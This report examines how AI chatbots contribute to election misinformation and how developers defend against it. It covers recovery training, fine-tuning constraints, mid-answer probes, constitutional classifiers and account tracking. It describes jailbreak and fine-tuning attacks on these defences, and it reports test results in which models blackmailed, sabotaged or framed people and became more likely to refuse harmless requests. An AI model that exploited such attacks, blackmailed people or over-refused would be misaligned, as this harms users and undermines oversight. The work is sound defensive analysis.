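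Production and distribution also aren't as separate as the argument assumes. The invented Iranian journalists reached established audiences because editors accepted their copy, and fluent English presumably helped. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how a claim seems truer to people when they see it repeatedly, and how AI can reword one message for many accounts. These paraphrases look like independent opinions, so they are harder for a platform to detect than identical posts.

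Simon and colleagues wrote before the 2026 persuasion experiments, which weaken their doubts about how much AI could improve a message but leave the argument about reach mostly intact. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, but add that even small effects could matter in a close election.

The sceptics have the better case about the typical false post in a large, well-covered country, but a much weaker one about obscure subjects and languages with few reliable sources, and about content that has to be well made to get past a gatekeeper.

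### The 2026 midterms

AI was far more visible in the US midterms of November 3, 2026, than it had been two years earlier. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project considered the new figure almost certainly too low.

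An AI-generated ad isn't necessarily deceptive, so Xinhua, China's state news agency, goes further than the count supports when it describes disinformation flooding voters' feeds. Some ads plainly tried to mislead or smear, such as one that showed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Others were crude enough to work as cartoons. These advertisers could also pay for airtime. AI companies' rules on foreign operations and fake accounts don't address an ad from a domestic campaign that can pay to show it to millions.

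NewsGuard tracked false claims instead of ads. By October 26, it had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, EconoTimes reports. X accounted for 57% of the appearances, and the list also included 24 segments on national cable news. The tracker doesn't show how many of the claims involved AI, or how many voters saw or believed them.

There is little evidence from after the vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), published on November 19, reports on a meeting of researchers and policy experts held days before the election, and describes AI's reliability and effectiveness as open questions. The lack of a proven AI-driven upset is weak evidence that none occurred. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government,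 the states and industry had weakened before the vote, so officials may have been less able to spot foreign campaigns. ISD also found that outside researchers had little or no access to the AI systems that platforms use.

The doubts apply equally to claims of large effects. Warnings before the election, like The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), were forecasts, and similar forecasts preceded the 2024 election. The public counts show a large rise in production and many false claims in circulation, but they don't measure attention or belief.

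### If a refused user can go elsewhere

If ChatGPT refuses to help a propagandist, they can switch to an open-weight model. For written propaganda, the substitute doesn't have to be very good. The model that DC Weekly used in 2023 was good enough to produce articles as persuasive as the ones the site had copied, and today's open-weight models are far more capable.

The gap may be larger in conversation. In a separate experiment, Velez and colleagues had two models argue with people about basic income. Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations, and DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, moved them by 0.56. A campaign that had to switch from Claude to DeepSeek would lose about a third of the effect but still have a very persuasive tool.

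Campaign operators still seem to like commercial products. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iranian operation that the company disrupted in August 2024 and had caught using ChatGPT again by June 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that also returned after its exposure and used other companies' tools to make videos. Both groups apparently considered the convenience worth the risk of another ban.

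This evidence is one-sided because OpenAI can observe only the campaigns that use its products, so it can't see any that have moved to models on their own computers. At least one network seems to have done so. In September 2025, the security firm Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, its name for the operation behind DC Weekly, was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3.

Much of what campaigns ask for would also be hard to refuse. The Iranian operators wanted better English and letters to editors. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins and help extracting usernames and removing links from text. Millions of people make such requests for ordinary reasons, so even a model with perfectly robust refusals would probably have helped.

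Refusals work best against people who won't bother to look for another tool. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a fake news item: 950 are casual users whose posts would each reach 100 people, and 50 belong to organised campaigns whose posts would each reach 10,000. If refusals stop 90% of the casual users and 10% of the organised ones, they prevent 86% of the fakes but only 23% of the views. Stopping casual users still helps, since one of their fakes can occasionally spread widely, but a falling attack success rate would greatly overstate the benefit.

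Propagandists' ability to switch to another model matters much less when people put their questions directly to a chatbot. A propagandist can write anything with a downloaded model, but that model doesn't answer the questions people ask ChatGPT or Gemini. A voter who asks one of those services about a rumour isn't trying to get around a safeguard, so the company's work on sources and accuracy protects that voter whatever other models exist.

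## Training models to stay safe throughout an answer

A model that begins a harmful answer usually finishes it, because ordinary safety training contains almost no examples of stopping partway. The most direct remedy is to write such examples and train the model on them. Other methods prevent fine-tuning from changing how the model begins its answers, have the model reassess its answer as it writes, or teach it the reasons for refusing. The studies of these methods report combined rates for many kinds of harm, or rates for specific harms such as blackmail, but no separate rate for misinformation.

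### Examples that turn back halfway

Qi and colleagues built training texts that they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, then the opening tokens of a harmful answer, then an abrupt refusal. Developers have to assemble such texts themselves.

The training minimises

α × average of [−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)].

The first part is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability even after k harmful tokens. The second part discourages the model from changing how it handles harmless requests x′, using the answers y′ it gave to them before this training. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2, which gives the refusals a fifth of the weight.

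Meta hasn't published its full safety training process for Llama 2, so the researchers couldn't add their examples to it. They trained the finished 7-billion-parameter chat model further on 256 recovery examples, mixed with harmless instructions. Half the time k was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, so the model had to learn to switch to refusing at many different points.

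Ordinary safety training mostly makes a model less likely to start complying with a harmful request. Recovery training also makes it less likely to continue if it does start. Consistent with this, the retrained Llama differed much more from its base model over the later tokens of harmful answers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after recovery training.

| Attack | Before | After |
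| --- | --- | --- |
| Five supplied tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 supplied tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-searched string, main test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-searched string, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied randomness settings, main test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied randomness settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The strings found by search remained the most effective attack, possibly because a search can adapt to the target model, whereas the supplied openings came from a fixed set. Retraining made Llama only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, it gave the better answer 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

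Later tests were less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 with the same kind of training. When given the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused to continue between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. The training had helped, but an attacker could still get past it by supplying a longer opening. The improvement was also easy to undo, since just 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after 100 supplied tokens from about 90% to 10%.

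Of these results, the one for AutoDAN is the most relevant to misinformation, because AutoDAN rewords the request without altering the answer, and rewording requests is also the usual way to get false content out of a chatbot. The attack succeeded against the original Gemma 2 in 92% of cases and against the recovery-trained version in 94%, so recovery training did not protect this model against reworded requests.

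### Keeping fine-tuning away from the opening

Recovery training offers limited protection against someone who deliberately fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues designed a separate defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It changes the fine-tuning objective so that the customer's data can freely alter the later tokens of an answer but can alter the first few only slightly.

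Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log P for each token in the customer's examples. The new objective replaces this with

Σ −(2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log Rₜ), where Rₜ = P_new(yₜ) / P_aligned(yₜ) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sum runs over every position t in an example answer. Rₜ compares the probability that the model now gives the example's token with the probability that the original safety-trained model gave it, and βₜ sets how tightly the objective holds that position. The effect is easier to see in the size of the updates. At each position, the new objective multiplies the ordinary update by

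wₜ = 2 / (1 + Rₜ^βₜ).

When fine-tuning starts, the two models are identical, so R and the weight are both 1, and the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The weight then falls as the fine-tuned model becomes more likely than the original to write the example's token, and it falls faster where β is large.

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has raised the probability of a compliant second token tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the weight there is 2/(1 + 10²), or about 0.02, so further learning at that token has almost stopped. The same increase gives a weight of 0.48 at the first token and 0.89 at the sixth.

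After training on 100 harmful examples, attacks on Llama succeeded 4.6% of the time with the constraint and 88.9% without it, and attacks on Gemma 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint also worked against examples that taught Llama to regard itself as completely obedient (8.1% instead of 79.5%) and against a hidden trigger (10.9% instead of 90.9%). Customers would lose little performance on most tasks. Llama learned to summarise conversations and write database queries almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma learned all three tasks about equally well either way.

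The constraint is part of the training software, so it protects only models whose training the company runs. OpenAI could build it into its fine-tuning service, because customers send data and never handle the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it with the ordinary objective instead. The constraint would therefore not affect the propaganda network CopyCop, which reportedly runs its own uncensored versions of Llama 3. Kazdan and colleagues showed that even on a company's own service, an attack can get around the constraint by teaching the model to refuse first and then comply.

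The objective has another limit for misinformation, which is that it holds the model close to its original behaviour even where that behaviour is unsafe. If the original model already accepts half of all requests to fabricate news, the objective preserves that tendency.

### Repeating the safety judgement during an answer

Any-Depth Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025, intervenes while the model writes, without changing its parameters. It uses the special tokens that chat software inserts before each of the assistant's turns to mark where the answer begins. In safety training, refusals come directly after these tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the same tokens in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as if it were starting a new answer.

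One version of the method, called Rethinking, copies the conversation at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It adds the special tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the new text contains a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

The other version reads the model's hidden state at the inserted tokens, without waiting for the model to write anything. It passes that state to a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. The researchers trained a probe for each model on about 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and tested it on different sets of requests.

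Gemma 2 had almost never refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Rethinking raised its refusal rate to between 79% and 94% across the four test sets, and the probe raised it to at least 99.7%. The probe also kept refusal rates close to 100% on models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, even after 2,500 tokens. Rethinking depended more on how well the developer had already trained the model to refuse. It worked poorly on the DeepSeek model but raised the refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 above 95%.

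The probe also worked against rewritten requests, reducing the average success rate of AutoDAN and three other attacks on Gemma 2 from more than 50% to 2%. A harmful answer looks much the same however the user disguises the request, so checking the answer can catch attacks that got past a check on the request. Fine-tuning did little to weaken the probe. After 1,000 steps on harmless data, Gemma 2 still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers with 100 supplied tokens, and after training on harmful data it stopped about 90%.

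Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and little extra memory, because the model has already processed the preceding text. The probe rarely raised false alarms, flagging 0.4% of harmless requests that contained alarming words and no more than 1.8% on any of seven ordinary benchmarks. Some harmful text can still reach the user between checks. The probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, which many commercial interfaces don't provide, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch the method off.

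These results are much stronger than those for recovery training, but they may not carry over to false news. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they grew longer. Instructions for a weapon become more obviously harmful as they get more detailed, but a false report about a minister may only look more like journalism with each added quotation. The hidden states of the models in *JailNewsBench* also gave a much weaker signal of falsehood.

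One of the test sets, AdvBench, contains a few dozen requests for fake news, and the probe's near-perfect score suggests that it caught most of them. But AdvBench consists of blunt requests for harmful content, so it can't show whether the probe would recognise a false claim in an article when the request never mentioned deception.

### Making the decision explicit

*SHALLOWDEFEND*, published by Ma and colleagues in October 2026, uses the first part of an answer for an explicit safety decision, because that part largely determines the rest. Before each reply, the model writes one line about what the user is really trying to do and whether helping could cause harm. It then writes a decision to comply or refuse, followed by the reply. Because the decision comes first, it influences the whole reply.

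The method targets attacks spread over several messages, each of which looks innocent alone. The researchers built complete conversations from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, then trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. In the simpler version, the model earned a reward of 1 if its last decision matched the known label and it wrote a reply. Without the reply requirement, the model could have earned the full reward by writing "refuse" and then nothing. No human or other model had to judge the replies during this training. A second version used a separate classifier to score the replies and gave the model a third option, which was to redirect the user to something safe.

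Ma and colleagues tested both versions on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives the results for the simpler version.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers, average of five attack tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe answers to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, first test | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
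| Harmless requests refused, second test | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Training accounted for most of Llama's gain but a little under half of Qwen's. When the researchers told the models to use the same format without training them to do so, the average rate of safe answers rose to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen.

Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in the second test. That test uses requests that sound dangerous, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower. The increase in refusals is still large, and for misinformation it would affect people such as novelists, teachers and fact-checkers, whose legitimate requests can look just like a propagandist's. The models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but the researchers ran those tests without the chat format, so the safety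 training had little chance to affect the scores.

When the researchers forced the untrained models to write "refuse" as their decision, every reply was safe. Forcing them to write "comply" made their replies far less safe. The trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones even when forced to write "comply", so training had changed more than the choice of label. But if an attacker supplied part of a harmful reply after a decision to refuse, both trained models became less safe as the supplied text grew longer, and Qwen soon did little better than its untrained version.

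The attacks in these tests also followed fixed scripts. A real user can read each refusal and try something else, so real attacks could succeed more often.

Using this method to train models against misinformation would create a labelling problem. The reward depends on labelling every conversation as either harmful or harmless, but two people can ask for the same story about a minister's bribe with opposite intentions. If half the conversations containing the same request were labelled "harmful" and half "harmless", no decision based on the request alone could earn the reward more than half the time. The model would have to use other clues in the conversation, and some conversations have none.

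### Teaching the reasons for a refusal

A model that has learned only which requests to refuse may fail when a request looks unfamiliar. Several companies therefore try to teach models the principles behind their refusals, hoping the principles will carry over to new cases.

OpenAI introduced its version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 for its reasoning models. The company first gives a model a request along with the relevant safety policy, and has it reason about how the policy applies before answering. It then removes the policy from the best of these examples and trains the model on them, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using a second model with access to the policy to score the answers.

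The best evidence that this kind of reasoning helps is that gpt-oss resisted Struppek and colleagues' attacks far better when it reasoned before answering. But most of the requests in those attacks concerned weapons, and a policy against deceptive content is harder to apply than one against weapons.

Developers may also find it harder to check whether a model is using its policy. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. A model could describe the rules correctly in its written reasoning while something else determined its answer.

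With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI also introduced a training method it calls safe completions, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within its policy. Its earlier training treated each request as something to accept or refuse. A chemistry question with both safe and dangerous uses might get a general explanation without the details needed to cause harm. For a request about a false claim, the model could safely write a clearly fictional story or an article that reports and corrects the claim.

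*JailNewsBench* offers an indirect test of safe completions because it includes GPT-5, which was trained to give them. GPT-5 still accepted about half of the unlabelled requests to fabricate news, and the harm scores suggest that most of those answers were not safe partial ones. The benchmark can't separate the effect of safe completions from that of the rest of GPT-5's training.

Partial answers also protect less against misinformation than against weapons. Someone who gets a general explanation of chemistry still lacks the dangerous details and may not be able to supply them. But a fake memo labeled as fictional can be used to deceive people once the label is removed, and ChatGPT's fast mode removed such a label in the Brennan Center's tests.

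### What Anthropic found when it taught principles

Anthropic trains its models on a constitution, a document of about 20,000 words describing the values, character and ethical framework it wants Claude to have. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode with the company's head of personality alignment, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's alignment blog describes a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model its written specification before the later stages of alignment training.

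*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that principles work better than examples of good behaviour. The Anthropic researchers studied fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of tests on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used answers in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

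About 3 million tokens of very different examples had the same effect as 85 million tokens of the closely matched situations. In the smaller set, the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so nothing prompted the assistant itself to do anything wrong. The quality of the explanations was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

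Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The comparison between the two kinds of training is the most useful result for misinformation. Training on examples that closely matched the test improved the test score but not the model's behaviour in a broader set of audits, whereas training on the advice improved that behaviour. If the same holds for false news, a model trained on thousands of refusals to write "fake news" might score very well on such requests but still write the same article when the request calls it something else. Training on explanations of why it is wrong to deceive readers might carry over better to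 these reworded requests.

Nobody has shown that these training methods work on requests for misinformation, where the user has the harmful goal and asks the model to help. Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail, sabotage and false accusations, which a model might do to reach its own goals. The researchers also say that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that other companies might not get the same results.

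*JailNewsBench* can't settle the matter either, because it tested Claude 4, and Anthropic made the main changes to its training later, beginning with Opus 4.5. The newer Opus 4.7 did well in a test that simulated influence operations, but the test was Anthropic's own and doesn't show how much the constitution contributed to the result.

Anthropic's researchers disagree somewhat about how well such training generalizes. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a more hopeful result. AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark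 the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Both can be right. The agents worked on failures that researchers already know how to measure, so they could test one idea after another and keep what worked. The study also used "deception" to mean dishonesty by the model itself, but a model can be honest with its user and still help the user write a lie for somebody else to read.

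### When the model never judges the request deceptive

Every method here depends on something recognising the harm. In recovery training, the developer does so when choosing the examples. In Any-Depth Alignment and *SHALLOWDEFEND*, the model has to do it while answering. If j is the probability that the model judges a request to be deceptive, and s is the probability that it then stays safe to the end of the answer, the probability of a harmful answer is

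(1 − j) + j × (1 − s),

assuming that the model always complies when it sees nothing wrong. Deeper training mainly raises s. Suppose it raises s from 0.80 to 0.99. For a weapon request that the model recognises 99% of the time, the failure rate falls from about 21% to 2%. For a false news request that it recognises only half the time, the rate falls from 60% to 50.5%. Even a model that never wavered after recognising deception would still write the other half.

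Recovery examples for false news would also be hard to construct. The first 50 tokens of an invented bribery report could just as well begin a true one, so a model trained to stop there might also cut off accurate reports. The method should work better on claims already known to be false, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, because the model can detect the falsehood from the claim alone.

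Training can help more when the request openly asks for fabrication, as in *JailNewsBench*. Safety data now contains very few such requests. Developers could add many more and vary their wording, language and claimed purpose. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that developers should pair these requests with explanations instead of bare refusals.

Neither more examples nor better explanations would help when the user presents a false claim as true, as in the request about full-time jobs under Joe Biden. A model can understand exactly why deceiving voters is wrong and still write that article if it doesn't know the employment figures.

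## Checks outside the model

A check outside the model can use information the model lacks, such as a database of fact-checks, an account's history or a human reviewer's knowledge. But the most common outside check, a classifier, usually works only from the text of the conversation.

### What a classifier checks, and when

A classifier that checks only the request can stop it before the model writes anything, but it can't see how the model would respond. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama Guard 2 passed a jailbreak asking for a fake news story meant to cause panic. The model's answer, a list of tips for inventing such a story, made the harm much easier to recognise. Checking requests alone, Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of those that the AutoDAN rewording attack had disguised for a large Llama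 model.

Waiting for the full answer takes time and computing power. Cai and colleagues tried a compromise in which very small models draft answers and the classifier judges the drafts. This took 97% less time than waiting for the large model, and on average it missed fewer jailbreaks, though the results varied widely.

A classifier can also work while the model is writing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one that Anthropic built for this purpose. After each token it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. If pₜ is the estimate after token t, and y is 1 for a harmful training answer and 0 for a harmless one, the training mainly minimises

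Σ −[y × log pₜ + (1 − y) × log(1 − pₜ)],

where the sum runs over every token. The best estimate at any point is therefore the share of training answers with the same opening that turn out to be harmful.

That share rises towards 1 for weapon instructions as details accumulate. But if true and invented bribery stories read alike and are equally common in the training data, the share stays at 0.5 through the last word, so any threshold blocks either all the stories or none.

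Stopping an answer partway also leaves the user with the text already shown. In one of Anthropic's tests, a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That is about 100 words, which may be too few for detailed technical instructions but is enough for a social media post.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

These classifiers are named after a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document about Claude's values. The chemical weapons version of the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids content about obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers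 fine-tune a language model on the results, along with ordinary harmless conversations. When a new danger appears, they can revise the list and generate new data without waiting for real cases of misuse.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and added 23.7% to computing costs.

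Sharma and colleagues had also invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on nearly every question in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, although this prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Anthropic's later summary, however, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws.

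The first version checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looked harmful only when read with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that checks both together. This increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half, so they added a classifier that needs less compute to screen every conversation and pass on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total in one version. In the latest system, the first screen is a probe that uses Claude's hidden states, which the model computes anyway.

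The table shows how well the systems resisted human testers. A serious failure means that an attack got fairly detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap screen added | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
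| Latest system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions, the rewards and the Claude model between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table.

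In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latest system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It adds only about 1% to computing costs.

### Attackers who adapt

Many published tests use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and change tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this, and all 12 failed. Human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none.

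*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to get secrets out of nine defended systems, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter on the output worked, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result favours outside checks, but the filtering was unusually easy because the programmers knew exactly which secrets to look for, and nobody can know the exact text of false stories in advance.

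Defences have become harder to break where companies have invested in them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one and more than seven hours on the other. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

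FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares companies' models by estimating what an attacker using the researchers' toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every subject tested. In July 2026 the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the researchers estimated that breaking them would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The tests also covered only chemical, biological and cyber threats, so a high cost is not evidence that a model resists requests for fake news.

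### Why the design suits weapons better than falsehoods

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what the blocking classifiers on its Fable models cover: offensive hacking, much of biology, some kinds of AI development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The list doesn't include misinformation, though Anthropic runs separate classifiers for its election rules. Several features that make the blocking system work for weapons would help much less with false claims.

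One check outside the model is a wide safety margin. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a single missed weapon project could be catastrophic. This inconvenienced biology students for a few weeks. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, the company cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A similar margin for misinformation would mean blocking nearly everything about politics, medicine and the news, which no general chatbot could do for long. The UK AI Security Institute likewise suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against when few legitimate requests resemble it.

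Anthropic also reduces the effect of false alarms by sending most blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. This is a real safeguard in biology, since the weaker model can offer less help to someone building a weapon. But a weaker model can still write fake news stories well enough, as the model DC Weekly used in 2023 did.

Someone building a weapon also needs many correct answers and, without expertise, can't tell which ones are wrong, while a propagandist may need only one article and can quickly judge whether it is good. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, one success takes 20 attempts on average. Ten take 200, which gives the company far more chances to notice.

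Even successful jailbreaks can leave a weapon builder with poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Writing a fake news story doesn't require graduate-level chemistry, so the quality of a propagandist's results would probably fall much less.

### Nearly a million false alarms

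Suppose people send a chatbot 100 million requests, and 10,000 of them are for disinformation. A filter catches 95% of these, or 9,500. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990,000 requests, or 999,900. Fewer than 1% of the 1,009,400 flagged requests are for disinformation.

In general, if p is the share of requests that seek disinformation, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of other requests that it wrongly flags, then

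share of flags that are right = p × c / [p × c + (1 − p) × f].

When p is tiny, catching more of the bad requests hardly helps. Even if a filter caught all 10,000, only 1% of the requests it flagged would be bad. Reducing f helps far more, as the table shows for a filter that still catches 95% of bad requests.

| Other requests wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
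| 1% | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 379,962 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 49,995 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 49% |

The second and third rows use the rates for Anthropic's first and latest constitutional classifiers, which filter for weapons. A misinformation filter would have trouble matching those rates because so many honest requests look like dishonest ones. Even at a rate of 0.05%, five out of six flags would be wrong.

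If the company blocked every flagged request in the 1% case, it would refuse 999,900 legitimate requests. Having people review the flags instead would take about 16,800 hours, at one minute each.

Reviewers can accomplish more by starting with the most serious cases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it answers. Claude names the kind of harm, explains its assessment in a sentence and gives the conversation a priority for human review. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. But those percentages measure agreement with the classifier, and both models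 could miss a lie that reads like ordinary news.

### Fact-checks, accounts and human reviewers

Claim matching compares a chatbot's answer with a database of claims that fact-checkers have already judged. Software picks out the factual claims in the answer, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for similar entries in the database. It then has to work out whether the answer supports or rejects the matched claim, since "the minister took a bribe" and "the minister did not take a bribe" are very similar sentences.

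The method needs a current database in many languages, from fact-checkers whom users have reason to trust. It should work best on recurring falsehoods, and it lets a company add a correction instead of refusing. It can't detect the invented bribe until somebody has checked the story, and it also misses facts arranged to mislead. It would have missed most of the fabrications in *JailNewsBench*, because a model had just made them up.

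Web search can fill part of the gap. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about candidates in the midterms. But a model that searches when a user asks a question may not search when the user asks for an article. In a data void, the search may also find only the falsehood.

An imperfect filter is much more useful when a company tracks accounts over time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an ordinary account that sends 100 requests gets one wrong flag on average. If wrong flags were independent of each other, fewer than one such account in ten million would get ten or more. An account that sends 100 requests for disinformation gets about 95 flags. But wrong flags aren't independent, because a political satirist can set off the same false alarm every day. A company therefore still has to look at what the account is doing.

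Companies do catch campaigns this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, has about 40 pages on influence operations. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they can't show how many campaigns the company missed.

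Account tracking requires a company to store conversations and work out which accounts belong together. An operator can make this harder by dividing the work among many accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes a related problem, in which rival developers often use networks of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The company estimates that new defences have cut the data these developers harvest by 90% to 99%. But copying a model takes an enormous number of answers, while the Iranian operators OpenAI caught published about 100 articles in more than a year, too few to stand out by volume.

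Companies could share account details, web addresses and digital fingerprints of images, which would help when a campaign uses one company's chatbot, another's video generator and a third's social network. Anthropic already passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Wider sharing needs common formats, a legal basis for passing on user data, and somebody to verify each tip, since one company's mistake could otherwise get an innocent person banned by every participating company. Sharing doesn't cover companies that don't take part or models that people run on their own computers. Fingerprints also work poorly for text, which a chatbot can reword in seconds.

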